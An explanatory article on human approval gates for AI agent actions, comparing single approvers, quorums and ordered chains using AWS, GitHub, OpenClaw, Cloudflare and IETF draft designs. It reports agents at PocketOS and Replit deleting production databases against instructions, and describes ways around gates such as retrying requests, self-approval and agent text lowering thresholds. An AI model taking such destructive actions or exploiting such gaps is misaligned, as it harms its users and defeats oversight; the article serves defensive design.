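# One approver or several: single gates, quorums and approval chains for AI actions

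## What an approval gate does, and the three ways to arrange one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as running commands, changing files, sending messages or placing orders. An approval gate holds one of those actions until an authorised person approves or rejects it. An organisation can let one person decide, require several people to agree, or send the request through a fixed sequence of people. The choice affects which mistakes get through and how long harmless work waits.

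Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes to delete the table `orders_old` from the production database, which customers depend on. The monthly invoicing job still reads from that table, although its name suggests that it is no longer needed. Without an approval gate, the deletion would run immediately. The gate is software between the agent and the database that stores the command, notifies someone with the authority to decide, and runs the command only after that person approves it.

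The agent proposes the deletion on behalf of the engineer, who is the requester. Anyone authorised to decide on it is an approver. An approver who allows this deletion makes a wrong approval, because it should have been blocked. If the table really had been unneeded, blocking the deletion would have been a wrong refusal.

Something similar happened on 24 April 2026, without an approval gate. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's production database with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds, with no request for confirmation beforehand. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), which draws on his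 post, puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

Crane is an interested party, and he blamed the infrastructure. But Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's own blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found an access token, in effect a long-lived password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. Railway's interface ran the command at once, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and gave users 48 hours to reverse such deletions, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Unlike a gate, an undo period lets the action go ahead, and a person has to notice in time to reverse it.

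According to Farrant, the agent at PocketOS already had an instruction not to run destructive commands without the user's explicit approval. Fortune (2025) reported a similar earlier case, in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during what its user called a "code and action freeze". Nothing outside the agent blocked the command in either case. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* sensibly concludes that rules in prompts and configurations are not enforceable controls.

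A gate therefore has to be outside the agent. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes one way to do this for software releases. A job that needs approval cannot read the live system's passwords and keys until a reviewer approves it. A job that skips the gate cannot log in unless a working token is available elsewhere, as it was at PocketOS.

### The same deletion under three arrangements

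Say the company names five database engineers as approvers. Under a single gate, the request to delete `orders_old` goes to all five, and any one of them can decide it. If the first engineer to look at it approves, the table is deleted, and the other four may never open the request. GitHub offers this arrangement for releases. A team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, and the release proceeds once one of them approves.

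A quorum requires a set number of approvers to agree, in any order. If the company requires approval from two of its five engineers, the rule is 2-of-5. In general, a k-of-n rule requires approval from k different people out of the n who are eligible, and a single gate is the case where k is one. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers a quorum feature called multi-party approval. According to its *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request to run a protected operation stays pending until enough members of an approval team have approved it. For one type of backup store, AWS tells customers to put at least three approvers on the team and require at least two approvals. Other vendors are adding similar features. According to Kawabata (2026), the database product Snowflake made approval by a second person generally available for critical operations on 4 August 2026.

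In an ordered chain, named people or roles must approve one after another. The company might send the deletion first to whoever owns the invoicing data and then, if the owner approves, to a security reviewer. Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package*, which covers requests for access to company resources, gives a three-stage example in which a request goes to the employee's manager, then the owner of the resource, then a security reviewer. Several people may be eligible to approve at a stage, but only one of them needs to. The request ends if an approver refuses it or if nobody responds.

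Microsoft adds the security reviewer because this person may know of risks the resource owner does not. A quorum offers a different benefit. Two database engineers picked from a pool of five probably know roughly the same things about `orders_old`, so the company gets a second judgement on the same facts. A data owner, by contrast, knows whether invoicing still uses the table, and a security reviewer might know that the company has promised an auditor to keep it. A quorum can also include people from different departments, but a plain 2-of-5 rule does not guarantee that the two who answer come from different ones.

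### Which actions, how many people, and who

Discussions of approval tend to mix up three design questions: which actions the software holds, how many people must approve a held action, and who counts as qualified to approve it. The subject here is how many people must approve, and in what order, if any. The other two questions still need a brief mention, because getting the number right may not make an organisation any safer.

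In the PocketOS case, the mistake was in choosing which actions needed approval. Requiring five people to approve every deletion would not have helped, because no mechanism held the command for approval. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* lists the missing approval step among several failures, including a token with far more power than its purpose required. Holding every action would also be a mistake, because people would spend their days approving trivial requests. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* limits the feature to a predefined list of operations and advises against using it where the overhead outweighs the risk.

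Even if a GitHub reviewer list has six names, only one of those people needs to approve. GitHub requires reviewers to have at least read access to the code, so being on the list is little evidence of competence. The US Air Force sets a higher bar for work on nuclear weapons, where two people must be present and each must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. For `orders_old`, the equivalent would be an approver who can find out which jobs read from the table, not just open the request page.

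Organisations must also decide whether people may approve their own requests. Microsoft doesn't allow it. GitHub lets customers choose, through a setting that stops people from approving releases they started. Railway's assistant, as Abdelwahab describes it, stages destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect, so the person who gave the agent the task can also check the result. All of these can be single gates, but they differ in how many people have looked at the action before it runs. Only one person has looked if the engineer approves her own agent's deletion, compared with two if a colleague has to approve it.

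### Four things that can go wrong

An arrangement may have to guard against four failures, and a second approver does not help equally with all of them.

The agent may propose something harmful. Nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete anything; in Abdelwahab's account, it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. He adds that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A second approver provides another chance to stop a bad proposal that the first let through, but doesn't improve the proposals themselves.

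An approver may misjudge the action. She sees the name `orders_old`, reads the agent's note that the table is unused, and approves. A second approver could help if he is likely to notice what she missed, but he helps much less if he relies on the same note. A common cause is a single fault, such as a misleading summary, that makes several approvers err together. How much the extra approval helps depends largely on how often that happens.

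A second approver helps most clearly when an approver is malicious or has had their credentials stolen, because one dishonest person or one stolen password can no longer push an action through. This protection depends on the two approvals coming from two different people. In February 2026, AWS began to require a one-time code, sent by email, with every vote, which closed a gap that let an administrator reset approvers' credentials and vote in their names (AWS, 2026). GitHub lets administrators bypass its protection rules altogether by default, though a customer can switch this off.

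Finally, nobody may answer. Requiring a second approval makes this more likely, because two people have to respond instead of one. A longer list of people who may respond makes it less likely. In k-of-n terms, "adding an approver" can therefore mean raising k or raising n, which have opposite effects. Microsoft lets a company name alternates who receive a request when the primary approvers have not acted on it. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a trial session every 90 days to check whether the members of an approval team still respond.

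When the time runs out, most of these products fail closed, treating silence, error or doubt as a refusal. An AWS request expires after 24 hours, and AWS counts missing responses as rejections. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* gives a limit of 30 days, after which the waiting job fails. This is clearly the right default for the deletion of `orders_old`, since keeping the table another day only takes up disk space. It is a worse default when an agent proposes to shut down a server under attack, because the delay causes harm. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that cannot wait.

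### Where the second person comes from

The practice of requiring two people is much older than AI agents. Its best-known form is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which is meant to stop one person from launching a weapon by accident or on purpose. In the US Minuteman missile system, two officers check a launch order against a code in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same before the missiles launch.

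Banks use a similar practice called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it before it goes through. Both practices follow separation of duties, a principle of accounting and management that splits a task so that nobody controls all of it. For example, the person who approves a payment should not also keep the record of it, and a cheque may need two signatures.

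Computer security researchers took up the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege and credited R. Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. They wrote that once different people hold a lock's two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Shostack reprints the passage in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*.

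These controls were meant partly to prevent accidents, and accountants also give both error and fraud as reasons to separate duties. But the designers required a second person mainly because the first, acting alone, might be dishonest or act without authority, like a clerk who pays himself or an officer who turns a key without orders.

A gate on an AI agent usually has another purpose, which is to catch a machine's mistakes. The agent proposes an action and a person checks it, so a single gate already resembles maker-checker, with software as the maker, though it may not satisfy a law or company policy that requires two people. Adding a second approver is worthwhile if the company distrusts its approvers or expects them to miss things. But that second approver checks the first approver, whereas the second employee at a bank checks the person who made the proposal.

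The missile crews also show that two people can follow a procedure perfectly without judging whether the action is sensible. Both officers confirm that the launch order is genuine, but the procedure doesn't require them to judge whether it is sane. Two approvers could treat the deletion of `orders_old` the same way, each confirming that the request came from the company's own agent and that the engineer did ask for disk space. They would both be right, but the invoicing job would still fail at the end of the month. To prevent that, at least one of them has to look up what reads from the table.

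## How a single gate works

Most AI agent products already ask for approval in some form. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or refuse individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may touch, and 14 let them write rules for it. No system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

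The survey is based on public documentation, so it may miss undisclosed features, and its categories don't separate products that need one approver from those that need several. In its main example, a developer using the coding agent Claude Code gets dozens of approval prompts during one task and answers them all herself. This is a single gate where the requester and the approver are the same person. A gate that any of several colleagues can answer needs additional mechanisms, partly because two of them may answer at once.

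### From proposal to execution

In the `orders_old` example, with five database engineers as approvers, the agent submits the exact deletion command and names the target database. A request for "permission to clean up old tables" would be too vague because it would cover commands that nobody had seen.

The gate checks that the request is well formed and writes a record with a unique number, a deadline and the status "pending". It notifies the five engineers only after writing the record. *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note for the open-source agent OpenClaw, specifies this order so that nobody can answer a request before its record exists.

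The engineers may see the request on a web page, in a phone app or in a chat message. In OpenClaw's design, all of these send their answers to the same service. The link in the notification only points to the request. To decide on it, an engineer has to log in, hold the permission to approve, and be eligible for that particular record, so forwarding the link to a colleague doesn't give the colleague permission to decide.

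The first valid decision settles the request. If it is an approval, a program other than the agent, which holds the database password, runs the stored command once. OpenClaw's design has five states, and a request can leave only one of them, "pending":

| New state | What moves a pending request there | Does the action run? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | An approver explicitly approves before the deadline | Yes |
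| Refused | An approver refuses, a trusted component returns a garbled answer, or the gate cannot reach any approver | No |
| Expired | The deadline passes | No |
| Cancelled | The agent's task stops, or the gate's software shuts down or restarts | No |

A restart cancels pending requests because OpenClaw keeps the executable command, which may contain sensitive details, only in memory. An approval that arrived after the restart would have nothing to run. The record stays for 30 days, so an engineer who opens an old link can see what happened.

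Approval and execution are separate events, so the gate must prevent one approval from producing two executions. OpenClaw's design gives each one-time approval a second mark to show that it has been used. A program that tries to run the command again finds the mark and stops. If the gate sets the mark just before running the command, a crash between the two steps leaves an approved action that never ran. If it sets the mark afterwards, a crash between the steps could let the action run twice. The first error is usually easier to fix, since someone can ask again, whereas a company that pays a supplier twice has to get the money back.

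OpenClaw also offers "allow always", which lets future matching commands run without a new request. Wang and colleagues warn that options like this silently widen what an agent may do. In a team of five, such options also let one engineer approve future commands that the other four will never see.

### When two people answer at once

Suppose two engineers open the request at the same time. One approves it, but the other remembers the invoicing job and refuses. A carelessly written gate would read the record, find it pending, and write the new decision in a separate step. If the gate reads the record for both engineers before it writes either decision, it accepts both, and the second overwrites the first. The record might then show a refusal even though the table is already gone.

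The fix is a single database instruction that checks the status and changes it in one step:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'refused', decided_by = 'engineer_2'
WHERE id = 417 AND status = 'pending' AND deadline > now();
```

The database applies such changes to a record one at a time. If the approval arrives first, the status is no longer "pending" when the refusal arrives, so the refusal changes nothing. Programmers call this an atomic update. The same condition enforces the deadline, so an answer that is a moment late also fails. OpenClaw's design uses its own server's clock and treats an answer at the exact deadline as late.

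The engineer whose answer didn't count needs to be told so. In OpenClaw's design, her page shows that someone resolved the request elsewhere, and the service returns the recorded decision. Some chat services, such as QQ, don't let the software remove old buttons from a message. An old button is confusing but harmless, because pressing it only shows the recorded decision.

Before this redesign, OpenClaw kept pending approvals in a running program's memory, and the rule that the first answer wins applied only inside that program. That may be enough for one developer at one screen, but once people can also answer from a phone and a chat channel, the rule has to be enforced in the database.

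### What the approver sees and what runs

If the approval page shows only the agent's summary, an engineer cannot tell whether the summary matches the command. A sound gate therefore builds the page from the stored command and ties the approval to that command, so the approval cannot be used to run anything else.

A gate can check that a command is the one that was approved by comparing digests, short fingerprints that change if any character of the command changes. It stores the approved command's digest with the approval and compares it with the submitted command's digest before running anything. If the approved command deletes `orders_old` but the agent later submits one that deletes `orders`, the digests differ and the gate blocks the command. European payment rules similarly require the code that a customer enters to confirm an online payment to be tied to one amount and one payee, and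 a change to either makes the code invalid.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites those rules as the model for its gate. The gate runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. It converts each proposed action into a standard form and builds the approval card from that form. The approver's phone then signs the digest, and the gate runs its own stored copy of the action once. The card shows any explanation from the agent in a separate box labelled as untrusted.

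The researchers tested the card with 15 language models as stand-in approvers, giving them 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. When the models saw only the agent's description, they refused 30% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. With the card, they refused 98% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test, because the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message contents. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%.

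This is good evidence that an agent's description can leave out what an approver needs to know. It is much weaker evidence about how often people would catch the problem, since no people took part, and an engineer on her fortieth request of the day may not read every field. In one of the paper's simulations, an approver programmed to believe the agent's text did no better with the card than without it until the researchers removed the explanation box. The 15 language models did about equally well with and without the box. Until someone tests this on people, leaving the agent's explanation off the first screen seems safer.

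Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten toolkits that developers use to build agents. In eight approval mechanisms, they could check whether the action that ran had to be the one approved. Three mechanisms ensured this, one ensured it partly, and four allowed a different action to run. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary, and they note that a careful developer can close several of these gaps.

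OpenClaw's documentation describes a partial version of the same protection for commands on a user's machine. An approval covers the exact command, the folder it runs in and, where relevant, its settings. If the command runs a script, the software also tries to track the script file and refuses to run it if the file has changed since approval. The documentation calls this file check best-effort because a script can load other files that the software doesn't track.

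Even an accurate card would not have saved the invoicing job, because the command doesn't mention invoices. The gate could look up which jobs have recently read from the table and add them to the card. The approver would then have a relevant fact that didn't come from the agent.

### Silence, errors and the log

The table above describes the behaviour that OpenClaw's developers are aiming for. In the released software that the note describes, a request that times out can still be approved, through a fallback setting for commands and another setting for plugins. The developers plan to treat a timeout as a refusal in the last of five stages, as a documented change, because people may already rely on the old behaviour. Until then, a company that installs OpenClaw should check both settings.

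Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents leaves more of this to the developer. Its function `waitForApproval` pauses a workflow, a stored series of steps, until someone answers. According to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the pause can last for months without keeping the agent running. If the person approves, the workflow continues. According to *Run Workflows*, also from Cloudflare, a refusal raises an error, and the later steps don't run unless the developer has written code to handle the error differently.

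The documentation is less clear about what happens when nobody responds. One of Cloudflare's code samples sets a limit of seven days, checks whether the answer is empty, and stops if it is. The basic sample on the same page has the same time limit but processes an expense claim without that check. If a timeout produces an empty answer, as the first sample implies, a developer who copies the basic one will build a gate that approves expenses when a request times out. It is worth letting a test request time out to check this before relying on the function.

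GitHub's gate for software releases is simpler. According to GitHub's documentation, only one of the listed reviewers needs to approve, and a rejected job makes the whole workflow fail. Gitploy's documentation page *Review* gives the same two rules for Gitploy, a smaller release tool, but Gitploy cancels an unanswered request after 30 minutes, while GitHub waits 30 days.

A GitHub approval also releases a whole job, which may contain many steps, along with the passwords and keys that the gate was holding back. This works well for a release that the team has already reviewed as code, but poorly for an agent that decides each command as it goes, because the reviewer would be approving the job rather than a particular action, such as a deletion.

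Cloudflare's second mechanism, Code Mode, comes closer to tying approval to an exact action. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When code written by the model calls that tool, the software records the tool's name and the values passed to it, then pauses before running it. After an approval, according to Cloudflare, the software reruns the code, fills in the results of earlier calls from its log, and makes the approved call. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* labels the feature experimental and advises caution in production.

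A gate should also record who decided. OpenClaw's design stores the approver's identity, the time, the decision and the text the approver saw in the record that settles the request. If invoicing fails at the end of the month, the company can find out who approved the deletion and what she saw on the page.

The approval log in Cloudflare's sample code has two problems. It has a column for the person who decided, but the name comes from the approval page, which sends "admin" with every approval. With five engineers, the log would show that someone approved the deletion but not who. The code also writes the log entry in a separate step before it settles the request, so two engineers who both click "approve" could create two entries for one decision. A developer can fix the first problem by taking the name from the engineer's login, and the second by writing the log entry in the same atomic update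 as the decision.

### Where one decision falls short

None of this helps if the wrong person approves the request. A dishonest engineer, or someone who has stolen an engineer's login, can open the request, read an accurate card and approve it. The gate will then run exactly the command shown on the card, and the log will record the account's owner as the approver.

Some products don't try to prevent self-approval. OpenClaw's documentation describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution. OpenClaw treats everyone who can log in to the central service as a trusted operator and doesn't claim to protect one user from another. Under its new design, the device that made a request may also approve it, unless the request includes a list of reviewers and the device isn't on it. GitHub had a similar gap until it added a setting that blocks self-approval, which teams still have to turn on.

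If GitHub's administrators are allowed to bypass the reviewers, they can click a button that starts all waiting jobs, and GitHub asks them to give a reason. A count of the people who can release a held action should therefore include these administrators.

A single gate also gives the decision to whoever answers first, and careful checking takes time. Suppose one engineer approves the deletion from her phone after ten seconds, while another spends ten minutes finding out which jobs read from the table. The table is deleted before he finishes. Adding approvers makes it more likely that someone will answer before the careful engineer is done.

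OpenClaw's design measures the time from request to decision, which a company could use to find approvals that took only seconds. The company could also add a delay between approval and execution, so that slower colleagues have time to object. This would work only if an objection could undo the approval, which OpenClaw's design doesn't allow because a settled record never changes.

A hasty refusal is final in the same sense, but only for that one record. Suppose an engineer refuses the deletion at 10:02. The disk is still full, so the agent proposes the deletion again at 10:05. The gate creates a new record and notifies all five engineers, and a different one approves. Everyone has followed the rules, but the first engineer's refusal has had no effect. A requester could do this on purpose, and an agent could do it just by retrying a failed step.

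Accepting repeated requests without limit is a design fault in a gate, and it weakens the rule that the first decision wins. People can reverse a refusal by asking again, but not a deletion that has already run. With unlimited requests, the action runs on the first approval, however many refusals came before it, and each new approver adds another chance of a wrong approval.

The software may also hide the earlier refusal from the next approver, unless the developer keeps a separate log. Cloudflare's toolkit has no separate status for a refused workflow, so a refusal will normally appear as an error, like any other failure. A developer can then restart the workflow from the beginning under the same identifier, which according to Cloudflare clears the error fields by default.

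The gate that Kodathala and colleagues built limits repeated requests by merging identical retries, capping the number of pending requests, and locking a requester out after three refusals. With these limits, a simulated approver facing repeated requests still let a harmful one through in 45% to 60% of trials, down from 100% without them.

With a pool of approvers, the gate should also attach the refusal to the action itself, so that if the agent proposes deleting `orders_old` again, every engineer sees who refused it before and why. The gate could send the new request only to the person who refused, which stops the agent from finding a more lenient approver but means that only that person can correct a wrong refusal. Or it could let two colleagues together overturn the refusal, while a first approval would still take one person.

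## How quorums and ordered chains work

A gate that needs two approvals has to store the first while it waits for the second, then check whether the two can be counted together. The second might come from the same person, refer to a slightly different command, or arrive the next morning.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) sets out unusually detailed rules for quorums and ordered chains. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The company EMILIA Protocol proposed it, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Version 04 is dated 6 September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

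### What the policy contains

The company writes a policy before any request arrives. Suppose it puts three of its engineers, Asha, Ben and Carla, in charge of `orders_old` and requires two of them to approve. In Schrock's format, with the names shortened, the policy would be:

```json
{
  "mode": "threshold",
  "required": 2,
  "approvers": [
    { "role": "database_engineer", "approver": "asha" },
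    { "role": "database_engineer", "approver": "ben" },
    { "role": "database_engineer", "approver": "carla" }
  ],
  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 900
}
```

The mode is either "threshold", which means a quorum in any order, or "ordered". The required number is the k in k-of-n. The roster pairs each approver with the role in which they may approve. The `distinct_humans` field stops one person from filling two places unless the policy turns it off.

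The last field sets the longest allowed gap between the first approval and any later one. The default is 900 seconds (15 minutes), compared with 24 hours at AWS. A short window gives an attacker less time to complete a partly approved request. If Asha approved on Friday and the request stayed open, someone who took over Ben's account over the weekend could complete it.

The program that runs the action must get the policy from a source it already trusts. If it accepted a policy attached to the approvals, whoever submitted them could attach one that requires only one approver.

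### The test, check by check

Each approver signs a separate copy of the request with a key held on their own device, which asks for a fingerprint or PIN first. The signed copy contains a digest of the exact action. Before the action runs, the set of signatures has to pass these checks:

1. The policy has a recognised mode, a required number of at least one, and a roster with someone on it.
2. Every signature is valid.
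3. Every signature refers to the same action.
4. Every signer is on the roster in the role they claim.
5. The signers are different people, and none of them is the initiator, Schrock's term for whoever or whatever proposed the action.
6. The signatures come from different device keys.
7. There are at least as many signers as the policy requires.
8. In ordered mode, the signers match the order of the roster, and the times on their requests increase.
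9. If the policy demands proof of order, each signature contains a link to the one before it.
10. Every approval falls within the time window.

One failed check blocks the action. The service that collects approvals applies most of these rules to each signature as it arrives and discards any that fail. The program that runs the action then applies all the rules itself, because the collecting service might be faulty or dishonest.

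Checks 5 and 6 catch different tricks. Asha could sign twice with different keys, one on her laptop and one on her phone. Or somebody could register one phone under both Asha's name and Ben's, so that a single key appears under two names. In the July version of the draft, a policy that turned off `distinct_humans` also turned off the check on keys. The September version always checks the keys.

Here is how the test treats four attempts to delete `orders_old`:

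| Attempt | Approvals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues | Asha at 10:00, Carla at 10:09 | Passes |
| Same person twice | Asha at 10:00 on her laptop, Asha at 10:05 on her phone | Fails check 5 |
| Altered action | Asha at 10:00 for `DROP TABLE orders_old`, Ben at 10:06 for `DROP TABLE orders_old CASCADE` | Fails check 3 |
| Late signature | Asha at 10:00, Ben at 10:20 | Fails check 10, because the gap is 1,200 seconds |

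When Asha signs twice, the collecting service rejects her second signature but keeps the first, so Ben or Carla can still complete the request until 10:15. If a signature arrives late, nobody can complete the request, and Asha has to approve a new one. In the altered request, the agent has added one word that makes many databases also delete other objects that depend on the table. Ben may have good reasons to approve the change, but Asha never agreed to it.

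The time check doesn't prevent backdating, as Schrock acknowledges, because it compares times that the collecting service writes into the requests. A service could stamp both requests 10:00, collect Ben's signature in the afternoon, and still pass check 10. The program that runs the action therefore also has to compare the request's expiry time with a trusted clock.

### Whether one refusal stops the action

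Suppose Asha and Carla approve the deletion but Ben refuses. None of the ten checks covers refusals. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the companion draft on individual approvals, makes a signed refusal final. The quorum draft repeats that rule but then describes one member's refusal as evidence that the party running the action can weigh. It is therefore unclear whether Ben's refusal stops the deletion or his colleagues can outvote him.

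For Ben's refusal to count, the program that runs the action must check for refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise, a service that collects responses could leave out his refusal and submit two valid signatures, which would pass.

*Approvals*, from Django Workflow Kit, a package for adding approval steps to web applications built with the Python framework Django, describes three modes. In ALL mode, every listed approver must approve, and one refusal ends the request. In ANY mode, the first approval or refusal decides the request, as in a single gate. In QUORUM mode, a set number of approvals is enough, but one refusal before that number is reached ends the request.

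Conga, which sells approval software for businesses, also offers a mode called "quorum", but without the veto. If the rule requires two approvals out of four and two people refuse, the request stays open for the other two. AWS counts silence as a refusal and still runs an operation once three of five people approve, which implies that one refusal can't block a request there either. Teleport's *Configure Access Requests* describes a product that controls access to servers and databases. Administrators can separately set how many approvals and how many refusals settle a request. Both numbers are one by default, so an administrator who raises only the number of approvals gets a quorum with a veto.

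The difference matters most when approvers disagree. Say that two of the three engineers would approve the deletion and one would refuse, that all three are willing to answer, and that they are equally likely to answer in any order:

| Rule | Chance that the refusal stops the deletion |
|---|---|
| First decision settles it (ANY) | 1 in 3, if the refusal comes first |
| Two approvals, no veto | None |
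| Two approvals, with a veto (QUORUM) | 2 in 3, if the refusal comes first or second |
| Everyone must approve (ALL) | Certain |

In this case, a two-person quorum without a veto blocks the deletion less often than a single gate. If only one of the three would approve, the single gate would allow the deletion one time in three, while the quorum would always block it.

For deletions, a veto seems the better choice. The engineer who objects may be the only one who remembers the invoicing job, and two approvals from people who have forgotten it don't make the deletion safe. However, a veto also lets one stubborn or mistaken approver hold up harmless work. It is harder to defend in emergencies, such as a server under attack, where one wrong refusal would do harm.

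Even with a veto, an objection counts only if it arrives in time. Django Workflow Kit cancels the remaining requests once the quorum is complete, so the third engineer can no longer object. If the company wants to hear from all three, it needs ALL mode or a waiting period before the action runs.

### When something changes between approvals

Under Schrock's rules, a change to the policy invalidates earlier approvals, just as a change to the action does. If the company replaces Carla on the roster after Asha has signed, Asha has to sign again under the new policy.

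In code review, a developer could similarly get approval for a harmless change and then add something else before it was merged into the main code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends a GitHub setting that cancels approvals when new code is added, partly because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge.

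GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that that setting now also cancels approvals when the merge base changes. The merge base is the point in the main code where the proposed change branches off. The developer's edits may be the same, but the reviewer approved them against a different version of the main code.

EP-QUORUM's digest doesn't cover the conditions around an action. If someone creates a report at 10:05 that reads from `orders_old`, Asha's approval from 10:00 still counts because the deletion command hasn't changed. The 15-minute window makes this less likely. A gate could also recheck which jobs use the table just before it runs the command, and ask for new approvals if the list has changed.

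Repeated requests create another risk, because a poorly designed gate might combine approvals from different attempts. Suppose Asha approves the deletion on Monday but Ben refuses. The agent asks again on Tuesday, when Asha is away, and Carla approves. The gate might add Monday's approval to Tuesday's and count two approvals. In Schrock's draft on individual approvals, every attempt gets its own random number, which each approver signs along with the action, so approvals from different attempts can't be counted together. The service that collects the approvals isn't allowed to choose the number, because it could then reuse Monday's.

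### Requesters and absent approvers

Schrock bars the initiator from approving, but defines the initiator as the entity that proposes the action, typically an AI agent. In the `orders_old` example, this stops the agent from approving the deletion it proposed, but not the engineer who asked it to free disk space. If Asha was that engineer, she can still be one of the two approvers, which leaves only one approver who had no part in the request.

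Django Workflow Kit has a similar gap. Its `allow_self` setting can bar the user who started a workflow from deciding on it. But if the agent starts the workflow under its own account, the setting bars only that account, and Asha can still approve. In either system, the company should separately record who gave the agent its task and bar that person from approving too.

A requester might also influence how many approvals the gate needs. In one of Teleport's sample configurations, a request normally takes three approvals, but one is enough if the requester's stated reason begins with a ticket number and the reviewer also gives a reason. An agent filing the request could lower the requirement from three people to one by typing "Ticket 12", unless the reviewer looks up the ticket. Schrock forbids letting anything an agent writes about its own request reduce the number of approvers.

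Absences are harder to handle because the obvious remedies weaken the control. One of the two remedies in Django Workflow Kit is delegation, which lets an approver pass their place to a colleague, optionally with an end date. The software then checks the absent person's permissions, not the stand-in's. It also stops anyone from deciding twice on the same step, so Ben can't approve once for himself and once for Carla. But delegation transfers only authority, not expertise. If a security reviewer delegates to a database engineer, the request still gets two approvals, perhaps with no one checking for security problems.

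The other remedy is escalation, which cancels all pending approvals for a step and gives the decision to one person, such as an executive. A step that required two approvals then requires only one. This may be acceptable in an emergency, but the company should treat escalation as a way around its quorum and limit who can use it.

Schrock restricts delegation more tightly. A stand-in can do only what both the delegation and the absent person's own authority allow, and the draft recommends no more than two links in a chain of delegations. These rules are still mostly theoretical, since Schrock lists delegation among the features the company's own software does not yet use.

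AWS lets an administrator propose replacing an approver, but the approval team must approve the change. This stops an administrator from packing the team with allies. It could also prevent the team from replacing members who have left, because if two of three approvers are gone and the rule requires two approvals, the remaining one cannot approve replacements. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, which gives the administrator a reason to propose a replacement while enough approvers remain to approve it.

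### Colleagues with the same job, or specialists in order

Two database engineers have two chances to notice the invoicing job, but they may have none of noticing the promise to the auditor. A chain from the data owner to the security reviewer covers both, but checks each only once. If the data owner forgets about invoicing, the security reviewer is unlikely to catch the omission while looking into audit commitments. A chain of specialists can therefore be as likely as a single gate to miss any particular fault. It covers a wider range of faults than a quorum of similar people, but the quorum is better at catching the faults its members all know to look for.

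A rule can require approval from different specialists without fixing their order. In Django Workflow Kit's ALL mode, a developer can list two groups, such as data owners and security reviewers. The software then requires one approval from each group, in either order. EP-QUORUM's threshold mode can't enforce this rule with a large roster, because it only counts people. If the roster holds a data owner, a security reviewer and three engineers, any two of the engineers can approve the deletion.

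In an ordered chain, a later approver can use what an earlier one found. For example, the data owner might write that invoicing stopped using the table in March, and the security reviewer could then ask whether anyone had told the auditor. Schrock recommends showing earlier decisions to later approvers in high-value chains. However, seeing those decisions gives later approvers a reason to check less, a problem that researchers have tested in experiments.

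A developer can build a chain in Django Workflow Kit by giving each stage its own state. In the documentation's example, a manager's approval moves a request from "manager review" to "finance review", and finance's approval completes it. The rule against deciding twice applies within one step, so a person who belongs to both groups might be able to approve at both stages. A developer who wants a different approver at each stage should test whether this can happen. EP-QUORUM, by contrast, compares all the signers in a chain with one another.

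EP-QUORUM's ordered mode also assigns each place on the roster to a named person, so a colleague in the same role can't step in without a new policy or a delegation. And if a company lists a data owner, a security reviewer and a lawyer, in that order, but sets the required number to two, the first two approvals are enough and the lawyer's signature is optional.

### How approvals could run backwards

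In the July version of EP-QUORUM, the strongest form of ordering had a flaw. Schrock claimed that nobody, including the operator of the collecting service, could reorder or backdate approvals without invalidating a signature. The September version withdraws that claim.

The July design linked each approval to the one before it. The security reviewer's request contained a digest of the data owner's request, and the reviewer signed both together. This didn't prove that the data owner had signed first, because the digest covered only the text of the data owner's request, which exists before the data owner signs it.

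A collecting service could therefore prepare both requests at 10:00, put the digest of the data owner's unsigned request into the reviewer's request, and get the reviewer's signature at 10:05 and the owner's at 10:30. It would then present the two approvals in the expected order, with times to match, and every check would pass. The record would show that the owner approved first, although the reviewer had signed before the owner decided.

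The repair adds the earlier signature to the digest:

```text
July:       link = digest(owner's request)
September:  link = digest(fixed label + owner's request + owner's signature)
```

The owner's signature doesn't exist until the owner signs, so the service can't prepare the reviewer's request in advance. If the owner signs again with a different signature, the link changes and the reviewer has to sign again too. Adding this protection to old approvals requires new signatures, not just a new label, though a company may still accept the old approvals under a policy that doesn't require proof of order.

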